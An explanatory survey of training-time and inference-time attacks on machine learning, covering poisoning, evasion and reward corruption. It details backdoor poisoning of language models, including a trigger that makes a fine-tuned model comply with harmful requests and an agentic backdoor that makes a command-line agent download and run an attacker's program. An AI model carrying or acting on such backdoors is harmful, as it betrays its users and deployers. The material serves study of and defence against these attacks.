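# Training-time and inference-time attacks on machine learning: how the two phases work, combine and are defended

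## Training, deployment and the two points where an attacker can act

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To filter spam, a developer collects messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate and runs an algorithm that finds a rule fitting those marks. The resulting model is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input (a message) into an output (a verdict). Adversarial machine learning is the study of what happens when somebody wants that function to fail. Researchers sort attacks mainly by when the attacker acts. A training-time attack corrupts what the model learns from, while an inference-time attack, also called a deployment-time attack, leaves the finished model unchanged and works through its inputs.

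### From data to a deployed model

Training is an optimisation problem. In supervised learning, the simplest setting, the developer has a training set $D$ of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct answer, its label. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction: zero for a perfect one, more for a worse one. Writing $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, the training algorithm looks for the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible:

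$$\hat\theta(D) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

For a spam filter, $\theta$ may be a list of word scores, while for a large language model it is billions of numbers. The algorithm adjusts these billions of numbers a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss on the latest batch of examples.

Developers then usually test the model on held-out examples and deploy it. The deployed model computes $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ for each new input, normally without changing its parameters $\hat\theta$. Some systems keep learning after deployment, so their training and inference phases overlap.

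Most machine learning methods assume that the training data and later inputs come from the same distribution, so a low loss on the first should mean good behaviour on the second. This assumption is called stationarity. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats it as the crux of the security problem, because an attacker can easily break it with some control over either the training data (a training-time attack) or the later inputs (an inference-time attack).

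Language models have a longer pipeline, which gives an attacker more points at which to act. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical one. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word in huge quantities of internet text. The model is then fine-tuned on a small set of ideal answers and trained further on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Different organisations often carry out these steps, so a company may deploy a model whose training data it has never inspected. At deployment, an application developer puts standing instructions before the user's text, and the application may also fetch web pages or documents and add them. The model receives all of this through one channel, with no separation between instructions and data.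 Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation by planting instructions in text that the model reads.

### Agents, rewards and world models

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a score instead of from correct answers. The model, called an agent, observes the state of its environment at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible. For example, a robot arm might receive 1 whenever it lifts a cup and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels the right movement at each instant, so the arm learns only from the reward. An attacker who can alter the reward can therefore alter the agent's behaviour.

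The word "agent" can also refer more loosely to a language model that calls tools and acts on the results to pursue a goal somebody has given it. Such an agent may or may not have been trained with reinforcement learning.

Trial and error is slow, and with physical machines it breaks things. Many agents therefore use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give a definition in two parts. An encoder turns the history $h_t$ of past observations and actions into an internal state, $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$. A predictor then gives a probability distribution over what comes next if the agent takes action $a_t$:

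$$P_\theta(z', o', r, c \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $z'$ is the next internal state, $o'$ the next observation, $r$ the reward and $c$ a safety cost. The predictor may also forecast events such as the end of an episode. The model can simulate a whole sequence of actions by feeding its own predictions back in, without taking any of those actions in the real world.

An engineer can state where the equations in a conventional physics simulator are valid. A world model instead relies only on the data it learned from, and it may predict only a compact internal state that no human can read directly.

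Where a fault in a world model appears depends on how the system uses the model's predictions. In planning, the agent uses the world model during deployment to compare candidate actions. In learning from imagination, the developer trains a policy on experience generated by the world model. The policy may never use the world model again, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can keep the biases it learned from that experience. Developers also use world models to test other systems, and a corrupted model could cause a policy to pass a test it should fail.

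### What the attacker wants, can touch and knows

Calling a system secure means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack on availability aims to stop other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity aims to make the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, such as a clean verdict on a malicious file. An attack on privacy aims to extract information about the training data or the model itself. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which an attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. These categories can overlap. A merchant who tricks a network filter into blocking a competitor's customers has made the filter produce the output he wants, which sounds like an integrity violation. The older literature classifies this as an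 attack on availability because the filter blocks legitimate traffic.

Capabilities are what an attacker can control or access. For predictive systems, NIST lists control over part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm and the inputs at deployment, as well as query access, which is the ability to send inputs and read the answers. For generative systems, the list also includes control over resources, such as a web page that the deployed model will read. The limits on these capabilities also matter. An attacker may be able to add training examples but not choose their labels, because a human annotator assigns them, or may control only a small share of the data, called the poisoning budget.

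As Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ if $\beta \ge \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is just under 4.8 per cent of the data. The theorem concerns the worst case in one formal model of learning, so it does not predict how well a particular attack will work on a particular system.

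An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings in full, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should also survive a less-informed one. For example, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows even the parameter values at every step of training.

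### From causative and exploratory attacks to stages of learning

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues divided attacks into these two kinds in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), writing with spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. They called an attack causative if it alters the training process by influencing the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and uses other techniques, such as probing the learner, to discover information. They also classified attacks by whether they compromise integrity or availability, and by whether they are targeted (aimed at one input or a few) or indiscriminate.

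Their 2010 paper illustrates the difference with spam. In an exploratory attack, a spammer misspells telltale words until a message gets through, which leaves the filter unchanged. In a causative attack, the spammer sends harmless messages before the campaign begins, using the same words as the planned advertisement. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that checks only which words occur, not their order or frequency. If the filter retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may later let the advertisement through. The attack depends on that retraining happening before the campaign starts, and it is less likely to work with words that are already strong signs of spam.

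Barreno and colleagues also modelled both cases as games in which the defender moves first by picking a learning procedure $H$. In the exploratory game, the attacker then picks a procedure $A_E$ that shapes the data used to evaluate the model. In the causative game, the attacker picks both $A_E$ and a procedure $A_T$ that shapes the training data, so a causative attacker can also act at deployment. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker can coordinate the two procedures. They also added violating privacy as an attacker's goal, which the 2006 scheme had left out.

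*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) used "poisoning" for a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. The paper considered this attack especially important in practice because an attacker usually cannot edit an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one, for instance by leaving malware samples where collectors will pick them up. In current usage, "poisoning" has largely replaced "causative", and "evasion" covers the main exploratory case, in which the attacker changes an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong.

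NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 divides attacks by stage of learning. Poisoning belongs to the training stage, while evasion, prompt injection and most privacy attacks belong to the deployment stage. The Berkeley group's 2006 axis is similar but divides attacks by whether the attacker influences training. The two classifications agree for a model that a developer trains once and then freezes. They can differ for a filter that retrains every week on its incoming mail, where an ordinary message sent to the deployed system may be a causative attack, meaning one that influences training. The stage of an attack can also differ from the time of harm, because an attack on the training data normally does its damage once the model is in use.

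A training-time attack changes what the victim's model learns, while an inference-time attack steers the trained model through its inputs. These are the standard names, and "preparation phase" and "control phase" are descriptive labels for the same two halves of an attack. Some attacks need both, notably backdoors, in which the attacker poisons training to plant a hidden behaviour and later activates it with a trigger in the input.

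Preparation in this sense does not include everything an attacker does in advance. In "Bayes vs. Bayes", an attack that John Graham-Cumming described in 2004 and that Barreno and colleagues summarise, the attacker trains a second spam filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then searches the copy for words that will get spam past the original. The attacker does this training before sending the spam, but on their own machine and without changing the victim's parameters. Training such a substitute model is offline work for an evasion attack, and guarding the victim's training data would do nothing to stop it.

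### The two problems in symbols

In an evasion attack the parameters $\hat\theta$ are a given. The attacker has an input $x$ and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the model's answer:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\hat\theta}(x+\delta) \neq f_{\hat\theta}(x)$$

The double bars denote the size of the change. For an image, this might be the total difference in pixel values, a mathematically convenient proxy for what a person would notice. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer $y'$ replaces the condition with $f_{\hat\theta}(x+\delta) = y'$.

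A poisoning attacker cannot set $\hat\theta$ directly. The attacker chooses data, the victim trains on it, and the parameters follow from the training. Let $\mathcal{T}(D)$ be the collection of all training sets the attacker could produce from the clean set $D$ within the budget, and let $C(\theta)$ measure how badly parameters $\theta$ serve the attacker. The problem is then

$$\min_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} C\big(\hat\theta(D')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta(D') \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D'} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

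This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The attacker chooses the data in the outer problem, and the victim trains the model on it in the inner one. The set $\mathcal{T}(D)$ defines the changes available to the attacker, who might be able to shift existing points slightly, replace some of them, or change only the labels. The cost $C$ represents the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attacker wants high error on all test data, while a targeted attacker cares about a single item.

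This nesting makes poisoning hard to do well. An evasion attacker can check a candidate change to an input by running the model once, but a poisoner has to train a model on each candidate training set to check it exactly. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the growing appeal of heuristic attacks, which skip the exact problem, to this computational burden. Against deep networks, attackers use approximations. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternating scheme that trains until the inner problem reaches a local minimum, adjusts the poisoned points against the resulting model, and trains again. It also describes back-gradient descent, which estimates the effect of a change in the data without solving the inner problem explicitly. The exact problem is still a research topic even for logistic regression, one of the simplest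 classifiers in use. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies tools from convex analysis and global optimisation to it.

### Both attacks as control problems

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats both training-time and inference-time attacks as optimal control problems, a framework borrowed from engineering. In optimal control, a system's state $s_t$ changes in response to inputs $u_t$ according to the dynamics $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t)$. The controller chooses inputs to minimise the sum of a running cost at each step and a terminal cost on the final state. For an attacker, the running cost represents effort or visibility, and the terminal cost represents falling short of the intended harm.

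In a test-time attack on an image classifier, the state is the image. The control input is the set of pixel changes, the dynamics are plain addition, and one step finishes the job. The model appears only in the terminal cost, which is infinite if the verdict has not changed. In a poisoning attack the state is the model itself, and the dynamics are the victim's learning algorithm. If the victim learns from one example at a time, say by gradient descent with step size $\eta_t$, each poisoned example $(x_t, y_t)$ is one control input:

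$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x_t), y_t)$$

The attack is then a sequence of steps that drives the learner towards parameters of the attacker's choosing.

It is tempting to sum this up as one step for evasion and many for poisoning, but Zhu's account is more careful. A victim who trains once on a complete data set gives the attacker a single step too, with the whole training set as the control input, and that one-step problem is equivalent to the bilevel one above. Evasion can likewise take many steps when the attacker modifies an input through a series of actions whose order matters. The lasting difference is in what the attacker steers: the input in one case, the learner in the other. (In Zhu's vocabulary both are "control", a wider sense of the word than in "control phase".)

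Zhu uses this shared formulation to suggest a general defence, which is to limit how controllable the learner is. He also applies the formulation to attackers who tamper with rewards. He acknowledges that it does not bring efficient solutions, because the dynamics of real learners are highly nonlinear and an attacker without white-box knowledge does not fully know them.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives every file a single score. The training set holds 100 benign files with a mean score of 2 and 100 malicious files with a mean of 8. Training computes the two means and sets a threshold midway between them, at 5. Files that score below the threshold pass as benign. An attacker has a malicious file that scores 6.

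In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the file so that its score drops by more than 1 point, perhaps by adding harmless padding, while it still does its malicious work. The attacker needs some idea of where the threshold lies, which query access can provide. Repeatedly halving the interval between 2 and 8 locates the threshold to within 0.05 in seven queries. Evasion leaves the detector unchanged, so the next file that scores 6 will also have to be modified.

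Poisoning means moving the threshold. Say the attacker can slip $k$ files that score 12 into the training set with the label benign. The benign mean rises, and the threshold becomes

$$t(k) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200 + 12k}{100 + k} + 8\right)$$

With 25 such files, the threshold is exactly 6. A 26th raises it to about 6.03, and from then on every file at 6 passes unchanged.

| Poisoned files at 12, labelled benign | Share of training set | Threshold | Change that a file at 6 still needs |
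|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.00 | more than 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.45 | about 0.55 |
| 20 | 9.1% | 5.83 | about 0.17 |
| 26 | 11.5% | 6.03 | none |

The middle rows show attacks that combine both phases. An attacker who can place only ten files in the training data cannot get the malicious file through unchanged, but those ten files reduce the change it needs by almost half.

A test on clean data might not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned detector makes no new mistakes on benign files, because the threshold moved away from them. It now misses malicious files that score between 5 and 6.03, but the test set may contain none of these if the developer's malicious test files cluster tightly around 8.

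The number of files an attacker needs depends heavily on the threat model. If scores can be arbitrarily extreme, eleven files at 24 are enough, and so is a single file that scores above 204. The number also depends on the labels. If a careful annotator marks each file at 12 as malicious, which it plainly looks like, the files still raise the threshold by raising the malicious mean, but the attacker needs 101 of them instead of 26.

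A developer could also refuse training points that look wrong for their label. Barreno and colleagues analysed such a detector in 2006. It treats everything within a fixed radius of its training data's mean as normal, and it retrains only on points it already classifies as normal, so extreme outliers are never added. The attacker has to place points right at the edge, wait for the centre to shift, and place the next ones at the new edge. If the detector began with $N$ honest points, moving its centre by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ attack points, even when the attacker supplies all of the new data. Moving it one radius therefore takes about 1.7 times as many points as the detector started with, and each further radius roughly triples the total.

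## Corrupting the training data

An attacker can calculate by hand how far each poisoned file moves the threshold of the file detector in the last example. The attack follows the same steps against a deep network, even though the network has millions or billions of parameters instead of one threshold and the attacker never sees the training run that sets them.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. An attacker wants the scanner to pass one particular bag as safe and can alter a small part of the images the developer will train on. The attacker changes some of these images so slightly that a human reviewer sees nothing odd and labels them correctly. The developer trains the model, tests it on clean images, finds nothing wrong and deploys it. The scanner works properly on other bags but passes the attacker's bag as safe.

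### What the attacker wants the model to do

An indiscriminate attacker might mislabel many examples or fill a text corpus with junk. The developer has a fair chance of noticing, because performance on clean test data falls.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how fast it falls. They trained matched language models that differed only in the share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens (the words and word fragments that make up a model's text). They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

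$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The fitted exponent $a$ was, unexpectedly, not a whole number. Training on clean data ends near a minimum of the loss, where the loss is almost flat. If the poison shifts the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the clean loss should rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that $a = 2$ is the generic result whenever the training objective depends smoothly enough on $\varepsilon$. They attribute the non-integer exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. They solve that case exactly for a regression model, but the explanation remains a hypothesis for language models. The exponent also changed with model size and over the course of training.

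A targeted attack, such as the one on the luggage scanner, barely changes accuracy on clean test data. The attacker has to choose the target input before training starts but does not need to modify it at deployment.

A backdoor works on inputs that the attacker did not anticipate at training time, as long as they contain its trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

### Clean labels and gradient matching

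Both targeted attacks and backdoors are simple for an attacker who can set labels. To get the bag through the scanner, the attacker adds a picture of it to the training set with the label "safe", and a large enough network will fit that example along with all the others. But annotators often assign the labels instead, and a picture of a dangerous bag marked "safe" is easy to spot. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct and the attacker can make only slight changes to the images.

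An early clean-label method, feature collision, alters a training image until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the target. This works when the developer only fine-tunes an existing network, because the representation hardly changes. A network trained from scratch learns its own representation, so the collision usually doesn't last. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on an 18-layer network trained from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 1.25 per cent of trials, while their own method, gradient matching, succeeded in 90 per cent.

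Gradient matching starts from the training step that the attacker would like the victim to take. Suppose the target image $x^t$ were in the training set with the attacker's label $y^{\text{adv}}$. It would contribute the gradient

$$g_{\text{target}} = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x^t), y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

and the victim would step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss on the wrong answer. The attacker cannot insert that example. They can, however, add small changes $\delta_i$ to $P$ ordinary images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, whose combined gradient is

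$$g_{\text{poison}} = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big)$$

The attacker adjusts the $\delta_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Only the direction counts here, because the size of gradients varies too much during training for anyone to match it throughout. A cap on how far any pixel may change keeps the images looking normal.

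In practice, the attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and holds its parameters fixed. They pick images that already carry the label they want the model to give the target, then adjust the pixels step by step to lower $\mathcal{B}$. Geiping and colleagues repeated this from eight random starting points and kept the best result.

A one-line approximation shows why this can work. If the victim takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g$ of a whole batch, clean and poisoned images together, the loss on the attacker's wrong answer changes by about

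$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g\rangle$$

and so it falls whenever the inner product is positive. Ordinary clean training tends to make the product negative, since it teaches the network the right answer for images like the target. The poison has to outweigh that. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, the victim's training ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, meaning a point where the loss has levelled off. When they tracked the alignment during real training runs, it stayed positive for the poisoned model only.

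The method also avoids most of the computation that the bilevel problem requires. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, simulates a few of the victim's training steps for each change to the poison and averages over 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days to poison ImageNet, a standard set of over a million labelled photographs. Gradient matching took less than four GPU hours. With changes to 0.05 per cent of the images, it succeeded against 80 per cent of newly trained networks.

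### Predicting the victim's training run

The proof requires the gradients to stay aligned at every set of parameters the victim's training passes through, but the attacker has aligned them at only one. The victim will start from different random parameters, shuffle the data differently and perhaps use a different architecture.

Small differences in how a model is trained can greatly affect whether poisoning succeeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, Geiping and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the training data and succeeded every time when the victim trained without further changes to the images. Many developers randomly crop, shift and flip images during training, a practice called data augmentation. When the victim did this, the success rate fell to 32.5 per cent. It recovered to about 91 per cent when the attacker applied similar random changes while preparing the poison.

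Poisoning also depends on how closely the victim's network architecture matches the one used to prepare the poison. On a common benchmark, poison prepared on one type of network succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the same type, 36 per cent against a similar type and 8 per cent against a less similar one. Preparing the poison on six networks, two of each type, raised the last figure to 35 per cent. An attacker who can list the likely architectures can therefore recover much of the lost success with more computation. Poisoning is harder when the victim's model is a black box. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on whatever data a customer uploads, the attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

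### Getting items into a web-scale dataset

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker's items are already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways to get them there.

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains in these lists have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the later users see different data. At 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, cost no more than $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers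 bought several domains, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for captions that already named the class they wanted, on domains that cost up to $1,000 in total, and replaced the matching images in their own copy of the dataset. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60 per cent of cases. The $60 is the price of access to a certain share of the data, and the attack they tested had a larger budget.

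The other route, frontrunning, suits sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which are taken at predictable times. An edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past logs that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also searched two image datasets for signs of earlier split-view attacks and found none.

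After Carlini and colleagues notified them, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed. The most widely used download tool can now check these hashes. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without them.

Researchers have also looked beyond Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections. An attacker who posts comments cannot know which pages a developer will use, so they estimated the chance that a comment could get into the training data through any given page. About 3.4 per cent of sampled pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction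 of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the developer's filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page.

At those odds, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they think automated posting could reach. Their estimate comes from simulated comments and a single filtering pipeline, and some sites may have bot protections that aren't visible in a saved copy of the page. Advertisements also put outside text on other people's pages, but they were useless for this purpose because the extracted text doesn't include their content.

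### A near-constant number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work on language models had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need to poison more of it. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs anywhere near that much poisoned text.

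The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

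The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's effect.

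To test other factors, Souly and colleagues then took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. More were needed when many of them fell into the same batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, and that putting many poisoned examples in one batch leaves fewer updates that contain them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in.

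Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they tried to make a model comply with harmful requests only when they came with the trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on sets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect. The model still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar-looking phrase. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

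The pretraining result is strong evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The behaviour planted in the main experiment, producing gibberish, is about as simple as a behaviour can be, and 13 billion parameters is far below the size of a frontier model. Souly and colleagues did not further train the poisoned models into assistants, and they name both this step and more complex behaviours as open questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

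### Harder behaviours and further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that makes an agent working in a computer's command line download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appears. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent were poison, and then turned them into agents with three further stages of clean training.

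The backdoor survived, but how well depended on the trigger and the form of the documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the intended victim's machines, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. The documents that produced the 92.7 per cent result stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the documents were imitation transcripts of an agent carrying out the command, the figure was only 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than knowledge the model has absorbed.

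All of these figures come from a poison share of 0.1 per cent, or about half a million documents. With only 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the rare-string backdoor fired on 1.4 per cent of prompts. This result comes from a single run, and the stronger trigger was not tested at such a low dose. The experiment also kept the amount of clean text fixed, so it does not contradict the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as clean text grows. It does suggest that this number, if it is constant, can be much larger for a harder behaviour that has to survive further training.

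The 2026 results differ on the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in larger ones. Graf and colleagues found that less of the poisoning's effect remained in larger models after fine-tuning. They poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with comments that favoured one brand over a competitor. At a poison share of 0.1 per cent, this raised the largest model's preference for the brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean instructions. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

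One possible reason is that the brand preference had no trigger. Clean fine-tuning acts on a model's ordinary answers, where the preference appeared, and may not affect a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular string. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Graf and colleagues also ran their poison through a step that some developers now use, in which another model rewrites web text before training. The rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims. It therefore filters out the behaviour that 250 documents are known to be enough to produce. Graf and colleagues' 250 pages are also not quite equivalent to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

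### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning where the attack works because of the clean data. In these cases, the number of poisoned examples is not the only thing that matters.

In their simplest case, they fine-tuned a small classifier on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent.

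The explanation they propose is a small regression model. In the poisoned images, the shape of the digit and the patch always occur together, so either could account for the label 7. Let $a$ be the weight the classifier puts on the shape and $b$ the weight it puts on the patch. In its barest form, the poisoned data only requires

$$a + b = 1$$

and training can satisfy this by putting most of the weight on the shape. The clean images show the same shapes without the label 7, which adds the requirement $a = 0$. That leaves $b = 1$, and the patch has become a trigger.

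The effect in language models was larger. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these poisoned lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

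The pattern has exceptions. A different model learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once it had 100,000 of them. Unrelated clean data did not produce the backdoor, and some minimum number of poisoned examples was needed however much clean data there was.

This can be reconciled with Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result, because their training sets always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and ended in a refusal. Their data therefore already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, so extra clean data could add little. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of examples by fine-tuning on it alone could therefore see no effect and still end up with a backdoor after mixing the batch into the full training set.

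## Corrupting rewards and preference labels

In reinforcement learning, an attacker who controls the reward can change the agent's goal while leaving its observations accurate. Suppose the robot arm described earlier receives a reward of 1 for knocking the cup over instead of lifting it. Its camera still shows the cup where it is, and the arm still learns correctly how cups move when pushed, but it uses that knowledge to knock them over.

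The equation that defines optimal behaviour makes the point precisely. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $V^*(s')$ is the value of the best action there. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the possible next states, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best action in a state is the one with the highest value. $P$ describes how the world works, and only $R$ describes what the agent should want, so an attacker who changes $R$ can reorder the actions without touching $P$.

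### Two actions and a cap

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and only the immediate reward matters. The first action's reward is 1.0 and the second's is 0.6. An attacker can make the second action look better by lowering the first reward by more than 0.4, or by lowering the first and raising the second by more than 0.2 each. If each change is capped at 0.2, the attacker can at best make both rewards appear to be 0.8. The attack therefore succeeds only if the cap is more than half the gap between the true rewards.

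The attacker's better option depends on how the agent learns. If the agent learns from a stored dataset, splitting the change between the two actions keeps each edit small. If it learns as it goes, lowering only the first action's reward usually requires less total change in the long run, because the attacker has almost nothing left to alter once the agent has switched to the second action. With the split version, the attacker must change the reward by another 0.2 every time the agent takes the second action.

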